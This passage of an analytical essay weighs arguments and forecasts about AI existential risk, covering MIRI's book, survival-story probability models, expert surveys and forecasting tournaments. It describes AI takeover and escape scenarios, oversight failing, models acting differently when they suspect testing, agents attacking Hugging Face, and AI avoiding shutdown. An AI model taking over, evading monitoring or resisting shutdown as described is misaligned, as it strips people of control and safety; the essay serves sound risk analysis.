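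Anthropic's checkpoint had a threshold set in advance and outside experts reading the private figures, but it still wasn't clear whether the company had crossed the threshold. The speedup had also surprised experts. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. A threshold is much more useful if the company has agreed to stop while the measurement is in doubt. Without that agreement, a company in a race has a strong incentive to treat a borderline figure like 1.97 as below a threshold of two.

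Narayanan is not very worried about AI self-improvement, but he thinks people could lose control if it became fully autonomous, and he considers full autonomy a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. People who disagree about nearly everything else could therefore agree to watch for it. But companies hand research over to AI gradually. Each new task they hand over will probably look much like the one before, and there will be no clear sign when people can no longer follow the work.

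## Is catastrophe nearly certain if superintelligence is built?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect slow adoption, better defences or human oversight to save anyone once a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest AI safety organisation, and Soares is its president. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same case for general readers.

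### The argument of the book

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the book starts with how developers make AI. They train a model without first working out the principles of intelligence, much as someone can water a plant without understanding its DNA. Developers can't read a model's goals from its billions of numbers or write a chosen goal into them.

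Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training produces strange preferences. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because it led them to eat energy-rich food. When people gained more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, a model that learned to win human approval might, with enough power, drug people so that they expressed happiness. Or its preferences might be as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

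Such preferences would leave no room for people. Most of us wish orangutans no harm, but we clear their forests because we want the land. MIRI expects a superintelligence to take the resources people need to live, and to remove people as a threat because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Waste heat from its industry might also make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some optimists hope it would trade with us instead, because in economic theory even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI answers that once people had cars, they stopped trading food and shelter for horses' labor and turned the surplus horses into glue.

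The next step in the argument is that the superintelligence would win. It's easy to predict that a strong chess program will beat you, even though nobody can say which moves it will play. MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as we do, and so fit nearly two hundred years of thought into a week. MIRI accepts Pinker's point that experiments take time, but expects such a nation to need fewer of them. Designers of space probes already plan carefully and run many simulations because each real test is expensive.

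Finally, engineers usually make complicated things work by failing and trying again, which they can't do if a failure kills them. They also can't learn enough from weaker systems, because a system that can't take over is in a different situation from one that could. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. AISI's experiments give this comparison some support, since the newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 but also suspected they were being tested much more often.

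### From possible to nearly certain

Reviewers were divided. Gowers read the book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but not well developed. *Book Review* was enthusiastic and agreed with the title, but would add "probably" before "dies".

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the critics who share their worry mainly about whether catastrophe is nearly certain. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) restate the argument as four claims that must all be true: current techniques can produce a superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower any oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. They suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to these claims.

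The "if" in the title sets aside the claim that current techniques can produce a superintelligence. For the other three claims to be 90% likely together, each has to be about 96.5% likely, assuming the ones before it are true. If each is 80% likely, which is already a gloomy view, all three together are 51% likely.

The claim about overpowering people is probably the strongest. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument that agrees with about half of the book, compares plans to contain a superintelligence to a plan by five-year-olds to trap a parent in a bedroom. The children don't know enough to see which parts of their plan give them away. This is convincing if the gap in ability is that large and the system has long-term goals. But the reviewer thinks the book barely defends its assumption that nobody can build a superintelligence that just answers questions well.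 People could choose to build only that, though companies are working hard on agents that pursue long tasks.

The claim about alignment is weaker. The example of sucralose shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another, but not that this nearly always happens or that the mismatch is nearly always deadly. Natural selection couldn't prepare people for sucralose before it existed, whereas developers can put a model in thousands of unusual situations and correct what they see. MIRI grants that training is much less random than evolution, but thinks training also settles on simple solutions that are barely good enough. Even if that is right, such a solution might include some concern for people. MIRI adds that most possible goals would be very bad for us, but this is another counting argument, and training doesn't pick goals at random.

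Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, points out in *More Was Possible* (2025) that chatbots' failures so far have not been very alien. They flatter people because flattery keeps customers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist, but developers have since made such hostility rare. She adds that Yudkowsky had already reached his current conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand and thought its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. If he would expect disaster however people built AI, his argument can't depend much on how they train it today.

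Yudkowsky's record is another reason to discount his confidence. Shariatmadari (2025) reports in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But as Shariatmadari says, someone who is overconfident and repeatedly predicts doom can "still be right".

### Only one attempt

Collier also objects that the book's argument depends on AI jumping quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book spends only two sentences on this. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from systems nearly as capable as the dangerous one, so they get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a jump.

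Each of them is partly right. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, and nobody can safely test what it would do with a real opportunity. But the slower the improvement, the more that system will resemble the ones before it. An earlier system might also overestimate its chances and try too soon, which would give people a warning. So Yudkowsky can show that there will be one critical test without assuming a jump, but he needs something like a jump to show that people are almost certain to fail it.

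The philosopher Will MacAskill pressed a similar point in a discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Defenders of the book say that present safety research is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient, since researchers may have help from AI systems about as capable as themselves, and may gain time by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. He and several other researchers think that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extreme, perhaps 1% to 40%, and that people should try many partial remedies at once. His own range is lower, at 1% to 10%, partly because he expects AI that has fully automated AI research to make only three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a much larger intelligence explosion a probability of 10% to 20%.

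*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website for the book, responds to rival plans by arguing that teaching a young AI to produce bland corporate prose tells us little about the aims it will have once it is "snowballing into superintelligence". This assumes the sharp break that Collier wanted them to defend. MIRI has a better answer that doesn't depend on such a break. It doubts that even a well-funded emergency programme could tell good alignment plans from bad ones, because there are few real experts and many people with a motive to exaggerate. That is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it hardly justifies putting the chance of failure above 90%.

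Rob Bensinger, who defended the book in the same discussion, thought the exact probability mattered less than what the two sides agreed on, including that AI companies are irresponsible and governments should get much more involved. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that the book emphasised a much stronger claim and failed to justify it.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories" that work like layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

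- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody can build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people could build it, but they ban the research and keep the ban in place.
- **Alignment:** people build it, but its goals give it no reason to destroy them.
- **Oversight:** it has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect this and disable it.

Each story has its own difficulty. A technical plateau would have to rule out both superintelligence and large numbers of human-level AI systems. A ban requires rival countries and companies to give up something each of them wants. An accident might persuade them to do so, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the age of airships, but only if AI clearly caused it and nobody could easily fix the fault. The attacks by AI agents in July 2026 fit these conditions poorly, because people could blame disabled safeguards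 and badly built tests.

An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would be aligned enough to avoid catastrophe. But it would still need electricity and chips, and might resist human control. And if a superintelligence left for space without hurting anyone, its makers would try to build another that stayed and made money.

Oversight has to keep working for a very long time. A system of controls with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year has about a 3% chance of failing within 30 years, but a 63% chance within a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes oversight look much worse than it would over a single lifetime.

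They estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the four stories' chances of failing. Each percentage in this table assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| View | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
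| Hopeful about alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

Even the pessimist, who expects every survival story to fail, gives humanity about a one in three chance of surviving. But the table gives the overall chance of doom, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. In that case, the technical plateau and the ban have already failed, and only alignment or oversight can still prevent doom. The pessimist's chance of doom then rises to 81%, and the moderate optimist's to 25%. These figures are only roughly comparable with MIRI's, because Cappelen and colleagues count permanent loss of autonomy as doom, while MIRI is predicting extinction.

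### When one failure makes another likely

The multiplication is correct only if each percentage takes the earlier failures into account, because the stories can fail for the same reason. Careless companies and governments, for example, would be bad at agreeing on a ban, at alignment and at oversight. It is easy to overlook this, judge each story separately, put all four at 50% and get 6.25%.

Suppose the people in charge are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, the ban, alignment and oversight each have a 20% chance of failing, and if they are careless, 80%. Each still fails half the time overall, but all three fail together 26% of the time instead of 12.5%. With a 50% chance that the technical plateau fails as well, the chance of doom is 13%, about twice the original answer. If a single cause made all four stories fail or succeed together, the chance of doom would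 be 50%.

Dependence can also work the other way. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a disaster, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. Here, successful oversight makes a ban less likely, and a visible failure could have saved everyone. This doesn't justify letting a city be destroyed, and Cappelen and colleagues don't recommend that. They suggest being ready to use accidents, or near-accidents, to win support for a ban.

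### The burden on people who aren't worried

Anyone who thinks the risk is tiny also has to say which survival story they rely on. Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement support a technical plateau, and Boudry's doubts about machine drives support alignment. LeCun relies on a mixture of alignment and oversight, and Narayanan mostly on oversight, through limits on what AI systems can do. Each gives reasons to expect his story to hold, but if it is the only one, it has to be very reliable for the risk to be tiny.

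In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, someone is 80% confident that a plateau of either kind will prevent extremely powerful AI, which leaves a 20% chance that it is built. To put the chance of doom below 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed. To put it below 1%, they must be 95% confident. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

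This is a fair demand, but the method's result depends on how many stories one lists. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success, such as several hostile AI systems holding one another in check, would halve every figure in the table. Carlsmith noticed the same problem with his premises, where adding steps tended to lower the total. The stories are therefore more useful for locating disagreements than for deciding whose estimate is right. If an optimist and a pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each of the four stories' chances of failure, they differ by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of doom.

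### Does certainty discourage people?

Pinker argues that people who believe humanity is doomed will see little point in trying to save it. Yudkowsky has invited this criticism. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April Fool's Day in 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky's book is more hopeful, and its last part points out that people got through the Cold War and acted to protect the ozone layer. Believing that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone is a reason to despair only if one also thinks a halt is impossible. Someone who holds that belief but thinks people can still refuse to build superintelligence has more reason to act than someone who puts the risk at 10%.

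The evidence from people's actions is mixed. Gowers admits that he put off thinking about the subject because he feared the duties it might bring. He wondered whether he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and made no big effort to reduce it. He did eventually read the book and join the advisory panel. Jacob Tsimerman, who invited him, gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, partly because he was very worried about extinction.

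MacAskill describes a less encouraging case, in which he failed to persuade someone to start funding AI safety, even though they took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled the philanthropic money going to the field. They declined because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they were sure would never happen. MacAskill suspects that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely responsible. The potential donor was put off by the proposed remedy rather than by the size of the risk.

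Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about existential risk did worst, but their result doesn't separate the effect of saying that catastrophe is likely from the effect of making prevention seem hopeless. A better experiment would describe the danger as either 10% or 95% likely, with or without a workable plan to prevent it, and then compare how many people in each group gave money or wrote to a politician.

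Certainty may do more harm by leading active people to drop useful work. In *Book Review*, Alexander asked MIRI why he should fund it over better-connected groups, and it offered him "moral clarity". That may help a campaign for a ban, but anyone certain that alignment and oversight will fail has no reason to fund research on either. If each instead had an independent one in five chance of working, the chance that both fail would be 64%, and research that doubled each one's chance of working would cut this to 36%.

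## How likely is catastrophe, and can the estimates be trusted?

MIRI's figure of more than 90% is unusual even among people who worry about AI. Most estimates from surveys and forecasts are far lower, though many are still well above the risk people would accept in an aircraft. The estimates also vary so much that a reader could find one to support almost any policy.

The estimates vary partly because the groups considered different questions. The table lists the main group estimates since 2022, with the outcome and deadline each group considered. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars.

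| Group and date | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Over half gave at least 10% |
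| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She and her colleagues released the 2024 results in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences, and most were academics. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and that 72% thought AI safety research deserved a higher priority.

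That looks like a rise since 2023, when the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, raised by some very high answers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). But Grace's team worded the question in several ways in 2023, and the share of people giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. Alexander doesn't say which wording his 2024 figure of "over half" comes from, so the change could be big or almost zero.

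One version of the 2023 question had no deadline and another covered the next 100 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year version, only slightly below the 16.2% for the version with no deadline. Either researchers think any catastrophe will probably come within a century, or they didn't pay much attention to the time span.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that small changes in a question's wording can produce very different answers. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, they gave even odds only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. If experts' forecasts about their own field depend this much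 on wording, their estimates of extinction risk deserve at least as much suspicion.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that the survey's questions lean towards doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace thinks misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes, including what worried them most. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers that this survey "suggests not". The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

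Who answers can matter even more than how the question is worded. Before a public event about AI and existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. Slight changes to the wording and improvements in AI since 2023 may explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are surely more worried than average. The 59 safety leaders in the table were going to a summit on existential security, and a reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* called them "heavily selected for belief alignment". Their 25% helps show what that community thinks, but it's poor evidence of what a typical expert thinks. Grace's surveys cover a much broader population, although researchers with strong views about AI may still be more likely to reply.

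### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, gave people more time to think by running its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, made forecasts, explained them, and could earn money by persuading others.

The AI experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the forecasts remained far apart. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

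By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

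This is a good reason not to treat 0.38% as the sober estimate and 3% as the biased one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, before these results came out, that anyone who trusts such estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. The results weaken that advice, because people who expected AI to improve slowly would see less danger from it this century. But the results don't show that 3% is right, since someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it will be.

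The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the views of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, under different scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe in the slow scenario at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and in the rapid scenario at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

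Splitting the forecast like this lets readers apply their own view of how fast AI is moving. Someone persuaded by METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic should give more weight to the rapid figures. But a catastrophe in this forecast isn't the same as an existential catastrophe. The term covers a disaster that killed a billion people even if humanity recovered, but not a permanent loss of control that killed nobody.

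The panel also considered much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, compared with 35% among the public. Superforecasters therefore don't seem relaxed about AI in general. The low chance of extinction they gave in 2022 probably had more to do with how bad they thought a disaster could get. All of these forecasts were made before the July attacks by AI agents, so we can't tell from them whether the attacks changed anyone's mind.

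Some studies use "catastrophic" for much less than this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. According to MIT Sloan, they judged that 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody took extra precautions. The threshold for a catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an expensive enough cyber attack could qualify without killing anyone. This lower threshold makes the results sound far more alarming than the panel's figures.

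### Warnings from prominent researchers

Individuals disagree even more than groups do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

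Christiano's warnings are especially interesting because he helped develop the methods companies use to train AI from human feedback. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). According to Forbes Australia, he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", though he gave no number for the risk.

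Christiano may not have become more pessimistic about what happens once very capable AI exists. Alexander quotes Christiano's earlier remark that there was a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. If Christiano still believed that and had come to expect human-level AI within three years, he would arrive at the November warning without changing his mind about the danger. A reader who expects slower progress could therefore agree with him about the danger but reject his three-year timeline.

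Time spans also change as people repeat these figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", then a few lines later calls it the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Her main complaint is that such a figure is only "a hunch with a percent sign", and that experts' reputations make it more convincing than it should be.

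### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful version of this complaint. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of extinction forecasts that nobody can justify to a sceptic, though they don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise. They discuss three ways a forecaster might try to justify one.

The first way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no good reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

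The second method is to work out the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. They can therefore estimate the risk of an impact bigger than any on record. Nothing comparable exists for AI. In November 2026, when companies were already pursuing recursive self-improvement, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argued that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where it is likely to lead.

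Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgment. That would be acceptable if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at forecasting AI catastrophe. Few people, for example, would believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Giving a high p(doom) can also show loyalty to a community. These suspicions are reasonable, but forecasters could err in the other direction too, as superforecasters did when they underestimated AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that there are reasons the risk might be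 underestimated, but they leave these out because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

Even accurate estimates might not help much if people can't interpret them. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They think forecasters express vague fears as precise-looking percentages, and policymakers then take only a vague fear from them.

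Another problem, raised in a reader's comment on their essay, is that it's unclear whether a p(doom) should account for what people do to prevent disaster. Astronomers can ask whether an asteroid will hit us if we do nothing. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable simply to sell them. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel gave lower figures because they expected early disasters to lead to protective rules. A government that took those figures as a reason not to make any rules would remove one of the reasons they were low.

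### The two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good forecasting record can hide a tendency to exaggerate rare risks. Two forecasters each predict a different series of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. The first always reports it, and the second does too unless it is below 1%, when she reports 1%. She therefore overestimates the chance of a one-in-a-million event ten-thousandfold.

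The first forecaster is better, but it would take an enormous number of forecasts to prove it. Suppose we use the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The second forecaster goes wrong only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up about 1% of the total. Her average loss on those events is only around 0.01, so her average score over all the events is worse by roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

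Luck affects the scores far more than that. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the typical error in an average over *N* forecasts is √(0.1/*N*). With ten million forecasts, this error is still about 0.0001, as large as the difference we want to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that we would need around a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the difference is even smaller and we would need about a trillion. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

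That conclusion is too strong, because the figure depends on the forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both equally, and around a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. A test that used only rare events would need even fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to think the estimates were too high.

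Nobody can find 300 unrelated events that resemble a takeover by superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that we can't check anyone's skill at this particular forecast, but the main obstacle is the lack of a reference class rather than the arithmetic of scoring.

They add that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to choose the high end of their range, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens. But a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the possible risks, weighted by how plausible each one is. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten, should report about 1%. That may look too high to a person who shares only the first belief, but it correctly accounts for the forecaster's doubt.

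### Precedents for the parts

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Matthew Tokson accepts that nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, but he thinks the missing reference class is less of a problem than it seems, because the risk can be broken into parts that do have precedents. We can estimate whether AI will surpass people in general by looking at the many narrow tasks where it already has. We can estimate whether such an AI would be misaligned from existing failures, such as a system that learned that the quickest way to sort data was to delete it all. And we can estimate whether it would destroy us from what people and invasive species have done to other animals. We can then multiply these estimates together, as Carlsmith did with his premises.

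This is a good answer to the claim that the estimates have no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor say that animal extinctions are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligence, but Tokson uses other precedents for that step. Some of his precedents could also now be replaced with much better ones. The July attacks are stronger evidence about misalignment than a program that deleted its data, and METR has now measured how fast one company's research is speeding up.

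A precedent doesn't necessarily give us a probability, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face prove that AI systems can cause serious harm that nobody asked for, but they don't show how often a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human survival. Animal extinctions are the weakest precedent, because although humans have wiped out many species, many others have survived alongside us or even done well, and none of them designed and trained us.

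As with the survival stories, multiplying rough estimates multiplies their errors. If each of Tokson's three estimates were three times too high, an answer of 11% should be 0.4%. The third estimate is also conditional on somebody having already built a misaligned superintelligence, the situation we have the least experience with.

Tokson doesn't claim an exact figure, but he thinks rough estimates are good enough for making policy, as they are for pandemics and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply, rightly, that an estimate that might be off by a factor of a hundred differs from a rough one. The precedents still help to rule out the extremes. An estimate of one in a million requires near-certainty that some step won't happen, and the events of 2026 make that harder to defend for the first two steps. An estimate of 99.9% requires near-certainty that every step will happen,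 including the one with the weakest precedent.

### Why informed people disagree

If people's estimates of the chance of extinction differed because they cared about different things, more evidence wouldn't bring their estimates closer. Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in 209 conclusions about existential risk from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They compared nearly every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one, and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs.

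They then traced each contradiction to its roots, the disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled some other question first. On average, about 40% of the roots were about what causes what, such as whether training can produce a system with dangerous goals. Forecasts, such as how soon superintelligence will arrive, made up 26%, present facts 19%, and values 11%. But in the debate about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, because people differed about what makes a relationship good.

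The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. The most common optimistic argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. These arguments are compatible, since an optimist could accept the first and still doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Language models did most of the analysis, and for about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection they had to fill in at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and one person's argument can appear in dozens of pairs. People may also leave their values unstated in an interview. Koçak and colleagues tried to recover these along with the other missing premises, but a model could easily miss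 some.

Their main finding is still believable, because a very different study reached a similar one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They spent months examining each other's reasons, but neither group changed its estimate much. As in the podcast study, they disagreed mainly about how the world works and what will happen, not about whether extinction would be bad.

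Part of the gap was about timing. When the two groups considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including large falls in population or well-being, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The definition for 2100 required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control. A project that included such disempowerment might have found a different gap.

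The participants also listed things they could observe by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Making such a list is a better test than asking people how confident they are, because they commit to an answer before the evidence arrives. But learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

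More evidence may therefore not bring people to agree, even if they share the same values, because they may interpret the same event through different theories. A pessimist can see the Hugging Face attack as agents escaping control, while LeCun's supporters can see it as a failure that people discovered, stopped and learned from. Both groups could have said in advance how such an attack would change their estimates, and it would be worth asking them now about the next one.

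## Does uncertainty argue for caution or for waiting?

Informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds or more, and nobody knows how to settle the disagreement soon. Some people conclude that companies should wait to build more powerful systems until they understand the danger better, while others conclude that governments should wait to intervene until somebody shows that the danger is real.

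### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI. He wrote that nobody today can foresee what AI will change, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would change. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also thinks that people who dwell on the future talk themselves into pessimism, because disaster is easier to imagine than how a changed society would hold together.

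Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, nobody could predict what would happen next, but few people would find that uncertainty comforting.

Alexander then considers a better version of the argument, in which Cowen may have meant that no invention has wiped out humanity, so we should assume the next one won't either. Alexander answers that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its ancestors. That count is shaky, since some of the older species evolved into the newer ones, but it shows that the conclusion depends heavily on which cases someone chooses to count.

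We have a sounder base rate for natural disasters. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, point out that humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out each century, we would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting this long. This suggests that the risk from volcanoes and asteroids is low, but we can't use our survival record to estimate the risk from machines that nobody has built before.

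Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures, just as the starship might carry scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium. But adding harmless possibilities to a list doesn't make the dangerous one less likely. A lack of proof isn't reassuring either. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

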